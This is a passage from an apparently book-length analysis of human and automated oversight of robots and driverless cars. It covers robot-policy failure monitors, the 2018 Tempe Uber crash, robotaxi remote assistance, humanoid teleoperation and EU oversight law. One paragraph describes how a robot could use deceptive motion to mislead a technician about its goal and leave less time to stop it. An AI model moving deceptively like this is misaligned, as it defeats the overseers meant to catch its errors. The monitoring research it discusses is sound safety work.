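Robots often move competently to the wrong place. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, ran two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks with instructions the models hadn't been trained on, and sorted the failures into four kinds. In about half of the failing instructions, the model misunderstood a description of position. For example, it took "the middle bowl" to mean the bowl in the middle of the camera image rather than the middle bowl in the row on the table. In nearly a quarter, it picked up the wrong object. In 22–23%, it had the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move, and in 5–7%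 it stopped after the first part of the task.

For more than 70% of the failed instructions, someone who watched the robot pick something up without knowing the instruction would therefore have had little reason to object. Those proportions won't hold everywhere, because the instructions were new to the models and often depended on relative position. A robot doing a familiar job may fail more often by fumbling, which is easier to see. The proportions also depend on one person's labelling of the failures.

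Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, make a similar distinction for automatic detectors. A detector can often recognise a missed grasp without knowing the instruction, but it has to compare the instruction with the whole movement to catch a robot that turns a block right instead of left. Their own detector, trained on such mismatches, was 90% accurate in simulation and 74% on recordings of real robots.

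Even when a robot obviously fails, its movements may not show why. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the example of a gripper that closes before it reaches a bowl. The model may have misjudged where the bowl was or closed the gripper too early, and the movement looks the same in both cases. The cause hardly matters to an overseer who only has to press stop, but it matters a good deal to whoever has to decide whether the robot can safely try again.

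### People who tell a robot what went wrong

People can be very good at diagnosing the failures they do see. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for a robot arm and revised them when someone described what had gone wrong. The researchers tested this on eight tasks, such as closing a drawer and folding a cloth. After up to five corrections from an expert, the arm succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts, compared with 30 of 80 when a vision-language model wrote the corrections.

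The difference between the model's corrections and the expert's varied a great deal by task. Both worked equally well for putting a banana on a plate or a block in a basket. But when the arm had to put an apple and some bread in a bowl, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the expert's corrections and in none with the model's.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the human advantage to errors that are hard to detect in camera images. When the system misjudged depth and released an object too far above a surface, a person could see the gap immediately and correct the robot, in one case by telling it to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". Physical actions should help an overseer in this way, because they can make a mistake visible to anyone watching.

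However, this is the researchers' own observation, and they didn't count how often people noticed such gaps. In their separate test with six participants, the software checked each step and asked for a correction only after it had found a failure. The participants only had to explain the failure, whereas an overseer has to notice it first.

Kwon and colleagues came closer to comparing a person with a model on the same evidence. A person watched a video of a failed attempt once and wrote one sentence of correction, such as an instruction to move down more between the first and second seconds. Software then used the sentence to adjust the robot's movements slightly. When the researchers moved a real robot's base, its success at picking up and placing a familiar object fell to 10 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With the corrections, it rose to 30 out of 30 in both. A vision-language model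 that watched videos of simulated failures and wrote the same kind of correction fixed none of them in up to ten attempts.

The researchers wrote these corrections themselves, and the model was GPT-5 mini, a small and now rather old model, with a simple prompt. A stronger model might do better, though Kwon and colleagues doubt that this alone would close the gap. They cite tests in which the much newer GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and still made mistakes in lift height, approach angle and timing, even when it seemed to understand the task.

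The person judged from a video how far the robot had missed by, so this doesn't seem to require being in the room. But the corrections worked only for errors of distance, force or timing. The person couldn't use them to make the robot take the other bowl, and two long tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, failed in all 30 attempts with or without corrections.

A correction can also do harm when nothing is wrong. In one simulated task, putting a mug in a microwave, Kwon and colleagues applied the same nudge to all 50 attempts. It rescued five of the nine that would have failed and spoiled eight of the 41 that would have succeeded. An overseer who steps in too readily makes the same kind of mistake, so overseers need to know when a failure is happening as well as how to fix it.

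### Software that watches the robot

Automatic monitors could help people notice a robot's mistakes, and some use evidence that human watchers don't have. Gu and colleagues trained a small program to score how likely an attempt is to fail, using a vision-language-action model's internal features. They found that failing attempts at quite different tasks produce similar features, so the monitor can work on tasks it wasn't trained on. In simulation, a failed attempt at one of these new tasks scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time. If the scores for failed and successful attempts follow normal curves of equal width, that is a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1.

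The researchers set the alarm threshold from the scores of successful attempts, choosing a level that only a small share of new successes should exceed. This works if the new attempts resemble the old ones, but these monitors become less accurate in a cluttered room or under different lighting.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer et al., 2025) describes a monitor that checks whether a robot's camera images look unfamiliar and whether the model's planned movements are uncertain. When the monitor raised an alarm only if both were true, it predicted 91% of failures with few false alarms. Raising an alarm if either is true catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but also stops more attempts that would have succeeded. Römer and colleagues suggest this second rule, which lowers the criterion in signal detection terms, for robots that could injure people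 or damage expensive equipment.

Other monitors watch the robot from outside, as a person would. *FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. About once a second, a vision-language model compares three camera views with the same views from before the movement began. It also receives position and contact data and a description of what success and failure would look like. In 100 simulated trials, it caught 48 of 50 failures and accepted 46 of 50 successes, which gives a sensitivity of about 3.2 and a criterion of about −0.17.

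It caught every dropped box and every wrong object. All six of its mistakes concerned contact or grip. It failed to flag two missed grasps, mistook three safe approaches for collisions because the hands looked close to the box, and judged that the robot was still holding a box it had correctly put down.

These numbers are impressive, but half of the trials were failures. If a robot failed at only one movement in a hundred, the monitor would catch nearly all ten failures in 1,000 movements but also raise about 79 false alarms, roughly eight for every real failure. An overseer who had to respond to every alarm might well start dismissing them. Results on a real humanoid could also be worse because a person steered the simulated robot through every trial and the simulator supplied accurate data on contacts.

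Monitors often do worse outside the setting where their developers tested them. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to compare images from before and after each step, using about 36,000 examples of success and failure. It judged 77–86% of robots' actions correctly on three sets of real recordings. But when Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested it and 12 other models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, the Guardian model averaged only 63%. Their measure averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%.

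The models did well when they could judge the outcome by seeing which object had moved. When the outcome depended on whether two parts had made contact, they did little better than guessing, and none scored above 60% on assembly tasks. They also tended to call an attempt successful when the evidence was unclear, which is more dangerous in an overseer than a tendency to call it failed. Cropping the picture to the relevant part raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

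Extra training on robot failures didn't reliably help either. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge that scored 95% on a familiar type of robot. On recordings from laboratories and robots it hadn't seen, the judge was slightly worse at telling successes from failures than the same model had been before this training.

### How well people do on the same recordings

Most of the tests can't show how people compare with these monitors, because the researchers score the software against human labels of each attempt as a success or a failure. The labellers can't be wrong by this standard, and they usually have plenty of time and know how the attempt ended.

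For each failed attempt, Gu and colleagues marked when a person would think the robot had failed or needed help, and their monitor could often raise the alarm around that time or earlier. But they marked only attempts they knew had failed. An overseer watching live wouldn't know which attempts would fail, and might also suspect many that go on to succeed.

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in a bin, with several kinds of failure. The study examined how each kind affected people's opinion of the robot's reliability. It did not test how early people saw each failure coming, though it could have done so by stopping the same videos partway through.

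### Reading too much into a movement

The main objection to relying on movement is that people see intentions where there may be none. A robot that glances at a valve before reaching for it seems to have checked it. But if a designer added the glance as an animation, it may play whether or not the robot checked anything. In the drone simulation described earlier, the robot turned towards each photograph as if looking at it, though its advice was random.

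Movements can still indicate simpler things, such as whether Pepper had finished processing. But a movement is useful evidence only to the extent that it depends on what is happening inside the robot.

Some of a robot's mistakes seem to show up as unsteady movement, but others don't, so smooth movement is not a reliable sign that a task is going well. In one of the failures that Gu and colleagues describe, a robot missed an insertion and its movements then became unstable. In others, the robot missed its grasp and carried on to the next step with nothing in its gripper. An overseer who had learned to watch for unsteady movement would have had a chance of catching the first failure, but would have needed to look at the gripper to catch the others.

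A follow-up experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether legible motion makes people better at predicting a robot's goal or only more confident in their predictions. They showed 90 people the first half of a dot's path, then asked which goal it was heading for and how confident they were. Some people saw a direct path, some a moderately exaggerated one, and others a very exaggerated one. Those who saw the moderately exaggerated path were both the most accurate and the most confident.

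The evidence for better accuracy is weaker than the evidence for greater confidence. The significant result was for a confidence score that penalized confident wrong answers, and with about 30 people per path, a few different guesses could have changed the accuracy figures. But people's confidence also fell when the path became very exaggerated, as we would expect if the path was confusing them. They were more likely to think, wrongly, that the dot was going to neither goal. An overseer who made this mistake would raise a false alarm because the robot had exaggerated its path to make its goal clear.

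None of the dots was going to the wrong goal, so the experiment can't show whether people are less likely to question a clear reach. They plausibly are, because legible motion looks deliberate, and Dragan's thesis reports that it raised trust. A fair test would include robots that reached just as clearly for the wrong valve, and would count how many of those reaches people stopped.

Dragan extended the same mathematics to deception, in which the robot chooses a path that leads the watcher to infer the wrong goal. A robot could veer towards line 5 and turn to line 6 at the last moment, leaving a technician who had come to rely on its legible movements even less time to stop it.

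## Safety drivers and remote staff watching driverless cars

A person can spot a car's mistakes from its movements only while watching it. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the person in the driver's seat had a clear view of the road and working controls, but she was looking at her phone. Robotaxi companies have since removed the driver. Their remote staff mostly wait for a car to request help, so they don't have to watch for hours, but they have little chance of catching an error that the car doesn't detect. When cars belonging to Waymo, the largest of these companies, drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, the people best placed to notice were probably passengers, road workers and police officers.

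### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests was doing about 44 mph along a street in Tempe. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

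| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
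| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its software also didn't account for jaywalking.

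Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not signal to the operator that this delay had begun. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. As a result, the operator's first warning came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman. In signal detection terms, the engineers had set a high criterion for braking to avoid needless stops, and relied on the operator to catch what the system missed.

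Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly, its standard braking would have avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

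### Where the operator was looking

The NTSB measured the operator's glances using video of her face from a camera inside the car. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. Nothing went wrong that time, so she had no reason to think it had been dangerous.

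In the last three minutes before the impact, the safety driver looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds. Her final glance down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked only afterwards.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The woman came into a driver's normal field of view 3.9 seconds before the impact, as the car left a bend about 74 metres from her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked hard within 1.9 seconds of that point would have avoided her. This estimate seems cautious. It subtracts the roughly two seconds a full stop takes from the 3.9 seconds available, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in that time. Stopping from 44 mph would have taken about 21 metres, so a driver could have waited about 2.7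 seconds before braking. When the operator looked up, the car was less than 20 metres from the woman, and even instant braking wouldn't quite have stopped it in time.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond when the car prompted her, but she wasn't reliably watching for errors that came without a prompt.

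The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control, and most of her trips over the preceding months had been uneventful. In the safari experiment described earlier, people checked their cat-feeding robot less often with each week that it worked. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. The car had no face or voice to win her trust, and she sat inside it with a clear view and a brake pedal, but she still looked away from the road.

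### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber banned operators from using phones and told them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. It could have used the cameras in its cars to check that they complied, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, the true number of operators breaking the rule was probably much higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for her performance a few months before.

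Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or discouraged the operator from watching television.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. The board had already cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both involved partial automation, which controls the car but needs a driver's constant attention.

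Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after 72 routine trips, and that it makes little sense to call her the cause and Uber merely a contributor. The operator did choose to stream a show, which broke a clear rule. But a company that gives people such a monotonous job and seldom checks how they do it should expect some of them to make that choice. Green's argument is more useful for designing oversight, because replacing the operator would have put someone else in the same position.

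When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. The company also removed the one-second delay before emergency braking. These are sensible changes, but a camera can only detect where the operator is looking, and a bored operator can stare at the road without taking much in.

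People who monitor driverless cars also have fewer errors to catch as the cars improve. Suppose a car averages 20 mph and makes one dangerous error every million miles. A person who watched it for 2,000 hours a year would see one such error every 25 years on average, and it's hard to imagine anyone staying alert for that long.

### What remote staff can see and do

Companies that run cars with nobody in the driver's seat have mostly stopped watching them continuously. Interiano explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that remote staff at Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, can give a truck information or advice when it requests help but can't drive it. Interiano was replying to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The table compares five of those companies.

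| Company | Who starts a request | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The car | Answer its questions or suggest a path | No, but specialists can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | The car | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Tesla | The car or a rider | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, restart its systems | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
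| Motional | The car | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No |
| Aurora | The truck | Give information or advice | No |

Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its agents don't watch any car continuously. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, and software assigns the request to an agent with the right training. The agent might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a way around an obstacle. The exchange usually lasts a few seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any car. The car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, resolves most requests itself before one arrives, and can reject the agent's advice. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the 2 mph tool only in training.

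Zoox's remote staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see its planned next move. This is potentially a big advantage over watching from the pavement, where people have to guess a car's plans from its movements. But the staff aren't involved in the car's decisions until it sends a request. Motional's staff see through the car's exterior cameras and sensors but can't see into the cabin. Tesla's staff monitor a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when software assigns it to them.

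Waymo won't disclose how many cars each remote agent handles. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, but many of those cars will be parked or charging. The fleet drives about four million miles a week. If it averages 20 mph, about 1,200 cars are moving at any moment, or 17 per agent. That is too many for one person to watch properly, but an agent who only answers questions doesn't need to watch them.

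This arrangement avoids much of the boredom that made the Tempe operator inattentive, who responded within three seconds when the system alerted her. But it depends on the car to recognise when it needs help. The Uber system didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, so a remote agent waiting for its request could have helped no more than the operator did.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

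Remote staff can also give the wrong answer when a car flags its uncertainty and stops. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

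The car had correctly stopped, but the remote agent who was meant to help it led it into an error. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the mistake, because the car was stationary and could have waited longer. Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain it either, because the agent was in Michigan. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the bus incident casts doubt on this. The criticism is fair because, although a car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, it has less basis for rejecting an answer it requested because its software was uncertain.

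Remote staff have even less influence over an imminent collision. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo states in its letter that requests to remote staff aren't meant to help a car avoid a collision in real time.

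### Who noticed the cars in the construction zone

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. The DMV cited repeated incursions into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

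The DMV didn't explain who noticed the cars or how long it took. Waymo's remote agents would normally have found out only if a car had requested help, and a car that had mistaken a closed lane for an open one probably wouldn't have done so. Waymo may have other ways of spotting trouble. But if someone at the company had noticed the first car immediately, they might have been able to keep the other two out, unless all three arrived within seconds of each other.

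People on the road had a much better view. One car tried to pass traffic that officers were holding back, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a clip of the incident that spread widely online. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) describes an earlier ride, in May, on Route 101. The passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car went through the cones and then immediately sped up, with police following. Slade evidently knew at once that something was wrong.

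Effective oversight requires knowing what is going on and having the power to change it. On that ride, the passenger knew the car was in trouble but had no driving controls. Remote staff had some influence over the car but may not have known about the trouble. The Tempe operator had the controls and could have seen what was happening by looking up. Taking the driver out of the car eliminated driver inattention, but it also split knowledge and control between different people.

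Fixing the fault across the fleet took much longer than noticing it on one ride. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, and restrictions and corrective measures followed, including a recall of nearly 4,000 cars in June. The problem returned within six months. After the November order, Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company told EconoTimes that it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists (*Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). If they sit behind the wheel, Waymo will need to make sure they stay more alert than the operator in Tempe did.

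### What two seconds cost at freeway speed

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) covers 60 metres while its overseer takes two seconds to notice a problem. It then needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set for its test cars. Suppose there is a parked construction truck 100 metres ahead:

| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | What happens at the truck |
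|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 metres | The car stops about 6 metres short |
| 2 seconds | 60 metres | It hits the truck at about 41 mph |
| 3 seconds | 90 metres | It hits the truck at about 62 mph |

At 30 metres per second, one extra second turns a safe stop into a serious crash. A remote agent has almost no chance of helping in time, because Waymo says a request and its answer take "a matter of seconds" altogether, and the car travels 150 metres in five seconds.

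Markey's office is concerned about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and remote staff. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 7.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. That distance would matter a lot for someone steering remotely, but a car travels much farther while a person reads a question and thinks about the answer.

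With written output, the overseer can avoid this time pressure. If the text-only agent at the water works drafts an instruction to open a valve, its software can hold the draft until the technician approves it. A two-second hesitation then only delays the work by two seconds, and the technician can correct the line number before anyone touches the valve. An agent that sends its command directly to a valve motor loses this advantage, even though it still has no body. The important difference is whether the overseer can review an action before it has irreversible effects.

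A car can sometimes wait for approval too. Motional describes a car that stops safely, proposes a plan for getting past an obstruction and lets a remote agent approve it or suggest another. This is much like reviewing a draft, and it works because the car is stationary or moving very slowly. On a freeway, stopping to wait for an answer can be dangerous. Waiting gives the overseer time to judge the action, but the overseer can still be wrong, as the remote agent was in the school bus case.

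### Whether safer cars need better overseers

Driverless cars may be much safer than human drivers even if their overseers miss some errors. In its letter to Markey, Waymo states that over its cars' first 127 million driverless miles, they were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, taking the cars off the road because their overseers are imperfect could lead to more injuries. But the figure measures the combined performance of the cars and everyone who supports them, so it doesn't show how much the remote staff contribute.

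Two fleets could drive the same distance and each have 20 injury crashes, even though only one depends on its remote staff. The cars in the first might make 20 errors that would injure someone, with the staff catching none of them, while the cars in the second make 200 such errors and the staff catch 180. Halving the remote staff would not change the first fleet's record but might make the second's disastrous.

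Injury figures also leave out errors that happen to hurt nobody, such as driving through a construction site or passing a school bus while the children are still on the pavement. Such errors are useful evidence about oversight because someone could have caught them and the next one might be worse. The overall figure may also hide differences between types of road, since Waymo used freeways in only some of its areas.

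Uber's crash record before Tempe would also have been a poor guide to its operators' attention, since it didn't show that some of them were looking at their phones. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two, and in one of those the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

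To judge the overseers, we would need to know how many errors the cars made, how many the staff caught, how quickly they caught them, and how often they interfered with a correct decision. It would also help to know how many errors a passenger or police officer reported first. None of the seven companies would even tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in.

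## Supervising humanoid robots and the rules that apply

Remote staff often do a humanoid robot's work themselves, whereas those supporting driverless cars mostly answer queries from the car's software. People in the room with a humanoid may not realise this and may credit the AI with a human operator's skill. European law will require that someone be able to watch and stop many autonomous machines, but it doesn't require anyone to show that these supervisors catch errors. Humanoids are also harder to stop safely than most machines, because a robot that has to balance may fall on someone when its power goes off.

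### A home robot and a warehouse robot

1X, a company in Palo Alto, California, makes a home robot called NEO, which is about as tall as an adult, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000. In its launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X promised that NEO would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. The owner can book a 1X "Expert" to guide NEO through a chore it doesn't know.

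The Expert wears a virtual reality headset and takes control during sessions the owner schedules, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* adds that the Expert sees the home through the robot's cameras. Owners can put rooms off limits and have the system blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report.

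It is unclear how much NEO can do without this help. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025, a person controlled it during every task, Fortune (2025) reports. 1X planned to deliver the robot by December 2026 but hadn't specified which functions would run without human help, according to OODA Loop.

1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the Expert as someone who can "remotely supervise" the robot. But an Expert who moves the robot's arms is teleoperating it, which is different from overseeing an AI. 1X says people help with unfamiliar chores while the AI does the familiar ones. Owners can leave a list of chores and go out, so the AI may work with nobody watching. That is sensible if the AI can tell which chores it can do, but if it mistakes an unfamiliar chore for a familiar one, nobody may notice until the owner gets back.

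Someone at home might also struggle to stop the robot. The launch announcement explains how people can start a chore, with a button or a spoken command, but not how a visitor could interrupt one.

Agility Robotics relies more on automatic safeguards for Digit 5, a workplace humanoid it unveiled in September 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that the robot constantly checks for people nearby and moves out of their way, stops or sits down. Companies including Amazon and Toyota already use Agility's robots.

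These safeguards have a big advantage over a stop button, because they don't depend on a bystander noticing the danger. But they protect people only from the robot's body. If Digit puts a box of the wrong medicine on a conveyor while at a safe distance from everyone, a person or another system still has to catch the mistake.

### Mistaking a person's skill for the robot's

An onlooker often can't tell whether an AI or a person is controlling a humanoid, because the body is the same. The movements may look similar too, since makers train their AI on recordings of people steering the robots. One of these people, Fernando Flores, can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). The Chinese maker Unitree tells customers that most tasks will need teleoperation for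 training, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports.

This ruins trust calibration because a human operator's successes are no evidence of what the AI can do. Suppose a resident has watched an operator get 95% of chores right through the robot, and the AI then takes over and gets 56% right. Figure, another humanoid maker, reported that 56% rate in September 2026 for its newest model in 30 homes that were new to it, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026).

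The formula for the best criterion shows how much this could matter. If the resident is as good at recognising errors as the overseer at the water works (a d′ of 1.81), and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion for the AI is about 0.13, which would catch 78% of the AI's errors. But a resident who doesn't know that the robot's record is somebody else's could reasonably conclude from it that the robot will succeed 95% of the time. That resident would set the criterion at about 1.63 and catch only 24% of the errors.

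The confusion could also affect how people try to intervene. A human operator will probably understand a shout of "careful, the baby's behind you", and a resident who has seen this work may expect the AI to understand it too. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the AI for an operator's clumsiness.

Makers' videos often don't make clear whether a robot is autonomous or a person is steering it. Token Runner looked at ten videos on 28 October 2026. Three, all by Figure, had a label marking the robot as autonomous, and one by AGIBOT had a partial label. Five by Boston Dynamics, Unitree and UBTECH had no label, and Token Runner couldn't check the tenth, by 1X, because it had no captions. None of the labels indicated when a person was steering. The sample is small, and a missing label doesn't mean that the robot was teleoperated.

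1X marked some scenes in its launch video as AI, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, confirmed that the robot was fully autonomous in those scenes. But the company's post of the video on X, which had 69 million impressions, had no label in its text. Many people may therefore have seen a capable robot without learning which of its actions were autonomous.

Even an accurate label provides little information about reliability. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, notes that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. Figure's success rate is more useful than its labels because it accounts for failures, including attempts in which a person has to step in for safety. Figure measured the rate itself, but it published an unflattering result, a 44% failure rate.

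Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to disclose when people are dealing with an AI such as a chatbot, as the law firm Cooley explains. People may also need to be told when a humanoid robot they think is an AI is actually teleoperated by a person, but the law does not cover this.

### What the AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act covers all four steps of oversight. It requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

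Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This is a good aim, but awareness may not change what people do. In the drone simulation, people deferred heavily to the robot even though it had told them it made mistakes.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The earlier date could apply even to the text-only agent at the water works, if it counts as a safety component of the water supply.

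A model that is already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Whether it has could be hard to judge for a robot like NEO, which 1X promises will gain abilities with every software update. The amendments also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

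The most important amendment for humanoids is that Article 14 will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation, which should include most workplace robots. The European Commission must instead add requirements to that regulation that reflect Article 14 and the Act's other main design rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that is a safety component of a machine, or is itself the machine, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A humanoid that uses AI to fold boxes but has a conventional safety system might therefore not be covered.

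The Commission's list of rules to carry over also leaves out Article 26, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers still have general duties to keep their staff safe, but a warehouse could use a robot that its maker designed for human oversight and have no AI-specific rule covering who oversees it.

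### Supervising an autonomous machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply from January 2027, well before the new AI requirements. It has rules for mobile machines that can work without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person remotely receive information from it and give it a few orders.

The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. To do so, the supervisor must be able to see where the machine is moving and working, directly or through something like a camera. The supervisor must also receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alerts about any danger that requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is off.

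These conditions are strict enough to rule out restarting a stalled robot from a phone without being able to see the room. But the regulation doesn't require the supervisor to watch all the time, so it allows much the same on-call arrangement that robotaxi companies use. That arrangement has the same weakness here when the machine fails to detect a danger, and a complete view of the room makes up for this only if the supervisor happens to be looking.

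An Expert who steers NEO's arms through a load of laundry would be doing far more than the regulation allows a supervisor to do, so it would probably treat the Expert as a remote driver or operator. A person's legal role could therefore change several times in an afternoon as the AI and the Expert take turns, which is another reason to show people nearby who is in control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if the control signal drops out.

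The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to work inside a protected enclosure, to detect people, pets and obstacles, or to do both, depending on the risk. Digit 5 is supposed to work without a fence, so it would rely on the detection option, which its sensors seem to fit.

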